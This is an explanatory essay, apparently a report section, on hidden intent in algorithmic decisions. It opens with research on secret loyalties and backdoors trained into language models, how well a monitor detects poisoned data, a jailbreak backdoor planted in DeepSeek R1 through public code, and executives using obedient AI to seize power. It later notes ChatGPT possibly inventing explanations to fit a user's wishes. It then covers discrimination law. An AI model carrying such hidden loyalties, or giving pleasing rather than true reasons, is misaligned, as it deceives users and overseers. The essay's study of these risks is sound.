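Investigators had a better chance of detecting the loyalty in the training data. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing the poisoned data, which carried the loyalty, with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

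When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, the monitor gave the highest rating to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned (71 per cent). At 6.25 per cent, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned (60 per cent), and at 3.125 per cent, one of three was (33 per cent). The proportion of correct alarms fell as poisoned data became rarer, but even 33 per cent is about ten times what random selection would achieve.

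The monitor probably missed many of the poisoned conversations. If the samples matched the mixtures, they contained about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave the top rating to five, three and one of them. These counts are so low that the percentages are only a rough guide. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable if a company can also check the false alarms.

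The loyalty hardly weakened as the poisoned share fell. The three models showed it in 62, 65 and 56 per cent of suitable conversations, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers kept the amount of poisoned material roughly constant and added more ordinary data around it, so the results do not show that a smaller amount would have been enough. No fixed test at level 4 detected the loyalty more than once in 30 attempts.

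Lamerton and Roger also gave the model a simple backdoor, in which one odd sentence always produced the same reply. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the original loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. If loyalties generally need much more data than backdoors, they will leave more evidence for someone who can read that data.

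Lamerton and Roger warn that this advantage may not last, because other researchers have found ways to pass a trait to a model through data that looks harmless, which this kind of inspection might miss. They did not test white-box methods. Earlier research has detected some planted behaviours by examining a model's internal activity, so an auditor with full access might do better than their auditor did.

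Their loyal models are also much closer to an ordinary backdoor than to the most ambitious kind of loyalty. They respond to one narrow situation with one kind of encouragement, and do not work out how best to serve the politician.

### Why senior insiders are the hardest to guard against

A junior engineer who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would have to get unusual data past colleagues and could not decide how the company tested the finished model. A technical lead might approve the data and choose the tests. A chief executive could order a confidential project, limit who knew about it and reassign anyone who asked awkward questions. Such actions are a normal part of both senior jobs, so the people in them would have an innocent explanation as well as access.

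Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. The danger is greatest if these leaders have replaced their employees with AI systems that obey only them. A chief executive could then have those systems make the next generation of models loyal to the executive without any other human knowing, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next.

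An executive who relies on human engineers to give a model a backdoor or secret loyalty risks that one of them will refuse, resign or leak the plan. Using AI systems instead would remove much of that risk, unless the systems also refused or reported the order. The same would be true for a shop manager who wants to cheat customers.

A foreign government could also gain a great deal from corrupting a widely used model, but it would first have to break in or recruit an insider, and the company would want to discover the intrusion. If the tampering benefits the chief executive, however, the security staff and internal auditors who might discover it work for the person they would be investigating. Controls on who can change a model's training therefore have to apply to executives too.

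Lamerton and Roger's fixed tests found nothing until the auditor knew the beneficiary's name. Executives are easy suspects to think of, though, and the head of the company that made the model would be near the top of any list. But favouritism towards a model's maker can have an innocent cause. The model may have learned a lot about the company from its training data and come to treat the company's views as ones it should share.

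### The objection that nobody has found one

No one has publicly proved that any of the most capable models in use has a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but such behaviour can arise without anyone planning it. A sceptic could reasonably say that researchers are worrying about something they have seen only in models they made themselves.

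People who take the threat seriously mostly expect its worst forms in the future. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but expected that this might soon change. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Lamerton and Kwon also refer to catastrophic loyalties becoming possible "in the future" when describing their research programme in *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. Such statements can go out of date quickly as models improve.

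One case suggests that outsiders can plant behaviours simpler than a secret loyalty in a widely used model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, which let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. This backdoor worked for anyone who knew about it, so it does not show that someone could give such a model a lasting preference for one person.

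The lack of a proven case is less reassuring because auditors are not good at finding secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that a clean black-box audit is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty, unless the auditor already knows whom to suspect. But a clean audit is not evidence that a loyalty exists either, and an accuser who treated it as a sign of successful hiding could never be proved wrong. Training data would provide better evidence, but outsiders seldom see it, even when they can query the finished model as often as they like.

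## Whether opacity hides intent or algorithms expose it

Companies usually keep their training data secret. This is one form of opacity, which means that outsiders cannot learn how or why someone reached a decision. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes deliberate secrecy from technical illiteracy and from the opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which people use it. Dividing the work on a large project adds another form of opacity, because no one person sees the whole design.

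### What each kind of opacity hides

Deliberate secrecy hides a model's design from people outside the company. Applicants and journalists cannot see which target a lender chose or which models it rejected, but the designer's colleagues often can, and a court may order the company to hand over its files.

Technical illiteracy hides a design from people who have the documents but can't interpret them. A credit committee might receive a table of wrongful refusals by group and fail to see that one candidate model treats a group far worse than another does. It could ask an expert, but that expert may well be the insider.

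Complexity hides how a model arrives at its scores, sometimes even from the people who built it. It does not hide why the insider chose that model, because the reason was never in the model's numbers, but the insider can use the complexity as an excuse. Nobody may be able to say exactly why a neural network refused a particular applicant, and listeners can easily conclude that nobody can say why the lender uses that network.

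Dividing work can hide a plan from everyone except the person who made it. Suppose one team selects the past loans, an outside supplier trains the model on them and a risk manager sets the threshold. An insider with influence over all three could shape the result through requests that seem ordinary to each recipient. An investigator who interviewed the recipients separately would hear honest accounts that revealed no plan. But dividing work can also cause unplanned harm when individually harmless choices combine badly, so a bad result from a large project is weak evidence of a scheme.

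### Why companies prefer to stay opaque

A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for a principal but has different interests and knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. A car owner has this problem with a mechanic who recommends an expensive repair. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies the idea to organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, with the organisation as the agent and the public as the principal.

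This description fits a government agency more naturally than a private lender, which works for its owners. Cofone and Strandburg reply that laws against discrimination give private companies duties to the public, which makes them the public's agents for certain purposes. The lender's duty not to refuse people because of their race is enough to make it an agent in this sense.

The interests of agent and principal can diverge when the organisation designs its model. Better decisions cost the organisation money, while rejected applicants suffer most of the harm from bad ones. The interests diverge again when someone asks how the model works, because disclosure can bring the organisation lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, while many of the benefits go to other people. An organisation can therefore have a strong incentive to keep its model opaque even if nobody in it wishes anyone harm.

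Automating a decision does not remove human discretion from it. Amazon developed a program to screen CVs and trained it on the company's past hiring decisions, which had favoured men. The program disadvantaged women. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that discretion had moved from the people who hired to the people who designed the system.

Organisations that withhold details of their algorithms usually say that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let people "game" the system to obtain decisions they do not deserve. They seldom say that they want to avoid scrutiny. New York City school officials have used both the trade-secret and gaming arguments to justify withholding details of the lottery that assigns pupils to schools.

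The fear of gaming is sometimes reasonable, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk only if four things are true:

- The model's measure is loose enough to leave room for cheating.
- The disclosed information concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
- The change improves a person's result without making them any more deserving.

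A hypothetical charity wants employees who are devoted to community service. Applicants can easily fake devotion if it looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, but few uncommitted people would volunteer ten hours a week for five years. Measures that are easy to game therefore tend to be poor measures even before anyone games them. One exception is a gang's secret meeting place, which police can use to identify members reliably until the gang learns it is being watched and moves.

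Trade secrecy is meant to reward innovation by stopping competitors from copying work they did not pay for. This justification is weak when a government has already paid a supplier to design a system. It is stronger for a lender that developed its own model, but even there the usual limits on secrecy are less effective. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, whereas each loan applicant sees only one decision. The lender may also have collected its data cheaply through ordinary business, so the secret could last much longer than the lender's investment justifies. Secrecy can also keep the people affected from checking a result, as the teachers in Houston found with their scores.

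Cofone and Strandburg would first require organisations to disclose how their decisions are distributed across groups, and an "error profile" showing how often each kind of mistake happens to each group. Disclosing these figures does not show competitors how to build the model or applicants how to cheat it. Large differences between groups would create a rebuttable presumption, meaning that officials would assume a problem until the organisation showed otherwise. The same could happen if one kind of mistake was much more common than others. If the organisation's explanation was unsatisfactory, it would have to disclose more in stages, with sensitive details going only to auditors, an expert agency or a court.

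This would work fairly well against Model 2, which the lender's insider preferred. Its overall accuracy looks respectable, but its error profile would show how unevenly its wrongful refusals are distributed. The lender would have to justify the difference before anyone had seen the model's code.

An insider who expected this would try to influence how the lender estimated its errors, since a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require organisations to disclose their methods as well as their results, and would treat a missing error profile as a warning sign. They point out that approval rates by group are visible even when true error rates are not.

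The figures still cannot show what anyone intended, and Cofone and Strandburg stress that the problem can arise even when decision-makers are not bad actors. The lender has its own principal-agent problem, because the insider is supposed to be working for the company. A lender unaware of the insider's plan might protect the insider by defending its trade secrets for commercial reasons.

### The bouncer problem

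Another possible remedy is to make the lender explain each refusal, but an applicant may be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. Computer scientists call this difficulty with remote models the "bouncer problem". A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour can tell a visitor in white shoes that the club does not admit anyone wearing them. The explanation fits her, and she cannot see what he tells the next person.

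Suppose the lender's real model, C, uses permitted facts p, such as income, and a forbidden fact f, such as race. For one applicant, C(p, f) = refuse. The lender then invents another rule, C′, which uses only the permitted facts and gives the same answer for this applicant, C′(p) = refuse. The lender sends the applicant the real decision with an accurate explanation of C′.

For any refused applicant, there is always a rule C′ that uses only permitted facts and also refuses them. At worst, C′ refuses only people with exactly this applicant's details, but there are usually many choices that are more plausible. Every yes-or-no rule has an opposite that reverses every decision, so exactly half of all the rules that use only permitted facts will refuse this applicant. A single explanation therefore cannot show whether the lender used race.

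The proof assumes that the applicant sees only their own details, the decision and the explanation, while the lender controls the computer and can invent a new rule for each person. It also requires the explanation to be true of the applicant and consistent with the decision. If the lender could give vague or incomplete explanations, deceiving people would be even easier.

The proof covers only the direct use of forbidden facts, not the use of proxies. Model 2 could treat one racial group worse without having race as an input. If an insider chose Model 2, the lender could still explain every refusal truthfully, and no applicant would learn that Model 1 had been available.

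Comparing applicants can expose a lender that lies about using race. Suppose two applicants differ in race but match on every fact the lender is permitted to use. If a model with fixed rules approves only one of them, race must have made the difference. Any such model that uses race will produce at least one pair like this, but finding it can take many attempts. If each tested pair has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the lie, a tester needs about 228 pairs for a 99 per cent chance of finding one that does. If the chance is only 0.3 per cent, the tester needs about 1,530. An ordinary applicant has one application, and a company can limit how many queries anyone makes. Even a long search that finds nothing does not prove that the lender ignores race.

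An investigator can avoid this problem by obtaining the actual model and running it, but only if there is a way to confirm that the lender uses that model, since the lender could hand over an invented one. The lender could deposit a fixed copy with a trusted third party before it makes any decisions. Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove that a remote computer ran an agreed program. Applicants who pooled their results could find contradictions without the lender's help, though they would have to share private financial details.

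### The case that algorithms expose discrimination

Kleinberg and colleagues consider investigators who do have this kind of access, and are much more hopeful. They argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone. Their argument has several premises, and each becomes less reliable, for a different reason, when an insider expects an audit.

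They begin with the premise that human motives are opaque. People accused of discrimination may lie about why they acted, or may not know. In one experiment, somebody asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. 60 per cent of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94 per cent when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when the person gave the empty reason of having to make copies. In other experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but insisted that the others had not influenced them.

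Statistics can reveal discrimination without identifying who is responsible for a particular decision. Researchers sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls for interview than those with African American-sounding names. This was strong evidence that employers discriminated, but it could not show that any one rejection was discriminatory. An investigator also cannot expect a reliable answer from asking a manager to judge the same application again with the applicant's race changed.

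The premise is well supported, but it also applies to people who build models. The lender's insider has a hidden motive and would lie about it. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this and call human builders the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms. But investigators have less to search with an algorithm. They can examine a few design choices, which people usually make over days or weeks, instead of thousands of quick judgements about applicants.

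Another premise is that a training process has a stated objective, whereas a manager can claim to be just looking for "good workers". Suppose a company trains its hiring model to predict punctual attendance and says it values that most. Its old performance reviews and promotions may show that it never cared much about punctuality. Kleinberg and colleagues regard such a contradiction as a "smoking gun" that is much easier to obtain than a confession.

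They also suggest comparing the company's choices with the alternatives. An investigator can check whether another target would have produced a smaller gap between groups, whether competitors collect different inputs, and whether the training sample resembles the company's full records. An unusual choice would suggest intent but would not be enough to prove it.

These checks would catch an insider who chose a strange target or sample, but not one who only picked Model 2 over Model 1, because both models could have the same stated objective.

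The argument also depends on the data and the model being kept. Kleinberg and colleagues would require companies to store all the components of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for examination and experiment. They admit that some systems, such as web search and online advertising, change so quickly that companies may not keep enough to reconstruct them. The law could require better records even for these systems. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract. Public agencies face a further obstacle because they often buy algorithms from companies that refuse to reveal how the algorithms work.

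An insider who knows about the record-keeping requirement may write down only respectable reasons, expecting an investigator to read them. Kleinberg and colleagues most want to examine the choice of target, inputs and training procedure, including the sample. A company could preserve all of these for Model 2 and still delete Model 1, so the records would also have to include rejected models and show who had seen their results.

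### What a rerun can and cannot reveal

The strongest premise is that investigators can rerun a model. They can change one fact about an applicant, such as whether she finished high school, and see whether the decision changes. They can also run the model on a whole population and compare the results by group. A lender's stored model can repeat 10,000 decisions in moments, which a human loan officer could not do reliably. The group comparison would expose the gap in Model 2 even if every individual refusal looked reasonable.

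Investigators can also measure how much accuracy the lender would lose by reducing the gap. If they trained a model like Model 1 on the stored data, they would show that the lender could have avoided the harm without losing accuracy. This would not show that the insider knew that, since the insider could claim never to have trained such a model.

Retraining also helps with cruder tampering. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a builder could hide code that lowers the predicted productivity of every female applicant, but argue that an outside expert with the same target, inputs and data could train another model and would probably get noticeably better predictions. Investigators could also feed the training program invented data in which Black applicants are more productive on average than white ones. If the resulting model still favoured white applicants by a wide margin, something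 in the program would be wrong.

Neither test would catch the choice of Model 2, which is as accurate as Model 1 and came from an honest training program. Rerunning a model on ordinary applications would not reveal a backdoor either. Kleinberg and colleagues were considering discrimination that affects whole groups, so these cases limit their conclusion more than they contradict it.

Finding race or sex among a model's inputs does not show whether its builder intended to discriminate, either. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a company whose managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest possible score. A model without sex as an input has to treat the ratings as equally meaningful for everyone, so it underestimates the women, whereas a model that includes sex may learn to ignore their ratings. An honest builder might therefore include an input that looks incriminating,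 while a dishonest one who expected an audit would probably leave it out.

### When a model has no single objective

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 about models used to choose among people by predicting a particular outcome, and noted that other algorithms would need a separate analysis. A general-purpose language model is one of those other algorithms. Its developer trains it first to predict text and then to give responses that score well on many kinds of task. Neither objective is specific to loans, so a lender that uses the model to assess loan applications cannot point to a training target that explains its decisions.

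The nearest equivalent is the lender's written instructions. Instructions that contain an explicit request for harm can be better evidence of intent than a numerical target, but an insider who expects an audit will write something as vague as the shop manager's "maximise profit".

Stored data are also harder to obtain. The developer has the training data and the lender usually does not, so the confidential records are split between two companies. The developer may replace the model with a newer version. The lender can still keep its instructions to the model, the applications, the model's responses and a note of which version it used. If nobody has kept that version, an investigator can read the old decisions but cannot rerun them.

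An investigator can rerun a language model with one fact changed, but the result is less conclusive because the same application can receive different answers on different attempts. Suppose a model refuses an application 30 per cent of the time under one name and 40 per cent under another. The investigator would need roughly 350 attempts with each name for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. Changing the name may also leave other signs of the applicant's background in the text, such as a school or a club, so the investigator has to decide what counts as changing one fact.

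Cofone and Strandburg include language models and AI agents in their proposal, but they acknowledge that error profiles come mainly from predictive models. For other systems they suggest equivalent measures, such as a consistent bias in one direction or unequal performance between groups. These measures suit a model that gives a lender a yes or no, but they are harder to apply when the model writes a summary and an employee decides, since the harm may lie in what the summary emphasises.

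### Where the two sides differ

The bouncer problem and the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about access to the model. An applicant who receives one explanation from a remote computer can verify very little, while an investigator with the model, the data and permission to experiment can learn things about the model that no one could learn about a human manager. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

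Scholars disagree about how far to trust companies to provide that access. Kleinberg and colleagues treat record-keeping mainly as a matter of cost and believe companies could automate much of it. Cofone and Strandburg expect companies to resist disclosure and exaggerate its dangers, so they begin with figures that companies would struggle to justify withholding. Their expectation seems safer when an insider may have influence over the records, but the two proposals are compatible. A regulator could use error profiles to decide which lenders to investigate, and investigators could then test the stored models.

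The optimistic argument is also strongest when "proving discrimination" means showing that a practice treats groups differently and finding which design choice caused the difference. Reruns are very good for this but much less useful for proving intent, because no experiment on Model 2 can establish whether the lender's insider had seen Model 1's results before recommending Model 2.

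## How the law treats intent when a model makes the decision

The law determines whether anyone has to find out what the lender's insider had seen. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional and means treating a person worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact covers neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects, whatever the intent. A well-hidden motive therefore helps a defendant mainly against claims of disparate treatment. Since April 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, which makes masking more useful.

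### Proving treatment and proving impact

People who discriminate on purpose rarely write it down, so courts accept indirect evidence. In employment cases, they often follow the steps the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* in 1973. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for someone else. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her. To win, the applicant must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

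A model automatically gives the lender a legitimate reason for each decision. If Model 2 gives an applicant from group B a low score, the lender can say it refused her because of the score, and it did refuse everyone else who scored as low. To show that this reason is a pretext, she would have to find out why Model 2 was chosen, and perhaps only the insider knows that.

Intent also has a narrow meaning here. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known that women would lose out. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show that the government acted "because of" the harm to a group, not "in spite of" it. The Model Penal Code would call this purpose rather than knowledge.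 Courts often apply the same standard in cases under civil rights statutes. So even if an investigator proved that the lender's insider had read both models' results, the insider could say they had accepted the extra refusals in order to meet a deadline.

Disparate impact comes from a case in which the employer's motives looked suspicious but the plaintiffs did not have to prove discriminatory intent. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept its Black employees in its lowest-paid department. In July 1965, on the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for jobs in the better departments. It also required a high school diploma, although white employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the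 Supreme Court held that purpose did not matter. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work.

Regulation B, the federal rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised this "effects test" for lending from 1977. An applicant had to show that a practice harmed a protected group more than others. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but it would still lose if it could meet that need about as well in a way that affected the groups less unequally.

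Model 2 would do badly under this test because it approves a smaller share of applicants from group B than from group A. The lender would answer that the model predicts repayment accurately. The applicant could then present Model 1, which is just as accurate and approves 80 per cent of both groups. Nobody would need to ask why the insider preferred Model 2, so hiding the reason would have helped the insider little.

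The test has limits even where it applies. In employment cases, Congress has reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, so a company that hides its intent may pay less even if it loses. The test also does not help against harms that do not fall on a group. Snoogle sold loan approvals to individual borrowers through its backdoor, which need not have changed the approval rate of any racial group.

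### The return to intent in the United States

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B. The rule has been in force since 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a critical account by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, explains that an applicant who relies on the new rule must prove that a lender intentionally treated people differently.

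The rule still allows claims about masking. Neutral criteria are illegal if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that worked out borrowers' race from their taste in music and used it to refuse loans, as Croll feared, would break the law. But the applicant would have to prove the intention, which the lender would have hidden.

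Model 2 might not fit the wording. Its inputs could be the same as Model 1's, and the insider could say they only chose between two finished models and never designed a proxy. A court might reject this argument as too literal, since a lender that adopts a model is applying it as a criterion for loans.

The applicant would also have to connect the insider's intention to the company, because the credit committee that approved Model 2 may have had no prejudice. Employment lawyers use the "cat's paw" theory for this situation. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who resented an employee's military service made reports that led someone else to dismiss him. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor acts in order to get someone dismissed and thereby causes the dismissal, even if another manager makes the final decision. A court could treat the credit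 committee like that manager, though *Staub* concerned a law that protects members of the armed forces, not borrowers.

Lenders can also exclude people before they apply. The old Regulation B covered "acts or practices" that would discourage a reasonable person from applying, which could include how a lender targeted its advertisements. The new version covers only statements and images, and encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging the people who never see the message. The National Consumer Law Center expects this change to increase digital redlining. A model that chose who saw advertisements for a cheap loan could exclude a group without leaving any refusals to count.

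Much of the older law remains. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act covers disparate impact. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject, but it cannot overturn the Court's reading of the statute. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans like the example lender's, applicants may be able to use state law. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may break state law. Federal rules also still require lenders to keep records and notify people of refusals, so some of the evidence will still exist.

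Four organisations sued to overturn the rule in May 2026. One is the National Fair Housing Alliance, which argues that the rule increases the danger from lenders' algorithms. Two others, BLDS and SolasAI, are firms that help companies test models for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. The final brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

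The dispute is over whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law does so when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's state of mind. The employment and housing laws both contain catch-all phrases about effects, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the housing law. The credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The National Consumer Law Center argues that it still covers disparate impact, because Congress modelled it on *Griggs* and regulators under both parties read it that way for fifty years. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute,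 so the CFPB's change of position does not settle the question.

Texas has written the same preference for intent into an AI law. *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 552.056*, as reproduced by FindLaw, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. Because of the words "by itself", an investigator can still use Model 2's results alongside other evidence, such as a message in which the insider asked for the model that refused more people from group B.

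The Texas section applies to any "person" who develops or deploys a system, so it could cover a supplier such as Snoogle as well as a lender, and its wording may also cover the insider. It exempts insurers that other statutes on unfair discrimination already cover. A federally insured bank counts as complying if it obeys all banking laws, so the section adds little to the bank's duties, which depend on the outcome of the dispute over Regulation B.

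### The cancelled humanities grants

In May 2026 a federal court ruled against a defendant that had blamed a model for its decisions. The case concerned the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant-holders sued after the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025.

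Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). She found that the government had violated freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the officials who chose the grants had no legal authority to do so.

Those officials were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI. The agency's own staff had already rated each recent grant high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to such subjects. Fox then searched the "not applicable" grants for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each one's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to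 reply with yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI and did not know what definition ChatGPT was applying. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT classified a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" whale skeleton pavilion as DEI, along with a plan to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also classified discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, giving the reason that the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon compared the two veterans' projects much as an investigator would compare two loan applicants who differ only in race.

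Fox copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he sent to the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written them. He objected to cancelling grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but added that it was "your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The cancellation letters still went out under McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed. McDonald later said he had been the final decider, but McMahon did not believe it. DOGE had two intermediaries, ChatGPT for the reasons and McDonald for the name on the letters, whereas the department chair in Rubel and colleagues' example had only her committee.

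The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and rejected it because of what people had done before and after ChatGPT replied. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question that set the test for each grant, and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify one case where he had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant.

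Fox had also defended the answers under oath. One of the cancelled projects was a film about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people after the American Civil War. Asked why the film counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race." When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race when it classified projects as DEI, he said no. McMahon concluded that the government "cannot treat AI output as the act of some independent, intervening actor".

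This reasoning would apply easily to a person who secretly wanted the answers a model gave, but the ruling offers less guidance on how to prove such a wish. McMahon listed several ways a government can violate equal protection. It can classify people openly by race, apply a neutral policy in an intentionally discriminatory way, or adopt a policy that has unequal effects and a discriminatory purpose. She treated the grants case as one of open classification. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "BIPOC" and "Gay", and hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations relied on a group's race, sex or religion. Courts apply the same strict test to open racial classifications whatever the government's motives were.

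DOGE also made its general aim public, announcing online that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The lender's insider would leave no such statement. Model 2 outputs a number instead of a sentence about the applicant's race, and a plaintiff would have to prove the purpose behind that number. The Constitution also binds governments, not private lenders, but a court deciding a case under a civil rights statute could use McMahon's reasoning about who is responsible for a model's output.

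ChatGPT's explanations may not have been the real causes of its answers. McMahon thought it might have generated reasons to fit what the user seemed to want. This made no difference for her purposes, because DOGE had used the explanations to justify the cancellations.

ChatGPT's role came out only because the court demanded more documents. The government first produced 27, none of which mentioned AI, and misrepresented them as the complete record. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700.

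By June the agency had begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. On 6 July 2026 the government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The appeal was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A higher court could uphold the result on the ground that DOGE lacked authority, without deciding whether a government can blame a chatbot.

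### Barring the excuse in California

California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Legislators were acting pre-emptively, since no defendant was known to have succeeded with this argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill. The analysis gives a Canadian example of an attempt. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and said the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...". A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay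 him $812.02 in damages and fees.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Such evidence can be relevant to whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was partly at fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The final law expressly lets defendants present evidence on those three issues.

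The shop manager who told a model to "maximise profit" can no longer argue that the model alone cheated her customers, but her remaining defences are more useful. She can argue that she could not have foreseen the cheating, or that the model's supplier was at fault. Customers who sue for fraud must prove that she meant to deceive them, and she can deny that without claiming the model acted alone. A bank with a backdoored model could likewise blame its supplier, Snoogle.

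AB 316 therefore blocks one crude form of agency laundering, the claim that only the machine is responsible. It does not help a plaintiff prove intent, and it leaves most plausible deniability intact.

### European law

European law already gives intent a smaller role. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains the rules under the European Convention on Human Rights, which EU law largely matches. Indirect discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate impact, occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a group, for example people of a particular ethnic origin. Only the effect counts, so a company cannot escape liability by proving that it meant no harm, and it gains little by hiding an intent to harm. If a firm deliberately used postcodes to avoid customers from an ethnic minority,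 the victims could win without mentioning the firm's purpose.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s based a selection program on its earlier admissions decisions. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people from immigrant families. Someone who wanted to keep such applicants out could have built the same program on purpose, and a law concerned with effects would treat the two cases alike.

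Direct discrimination in European law is only roughly the same as disparate treatment, because a claimant may not have to prove a hostile motive. In the British case *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a married couple, both aged 61, went to a council swimming pool. Mrs James got in free and Mr James paid 75 pence, because the council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

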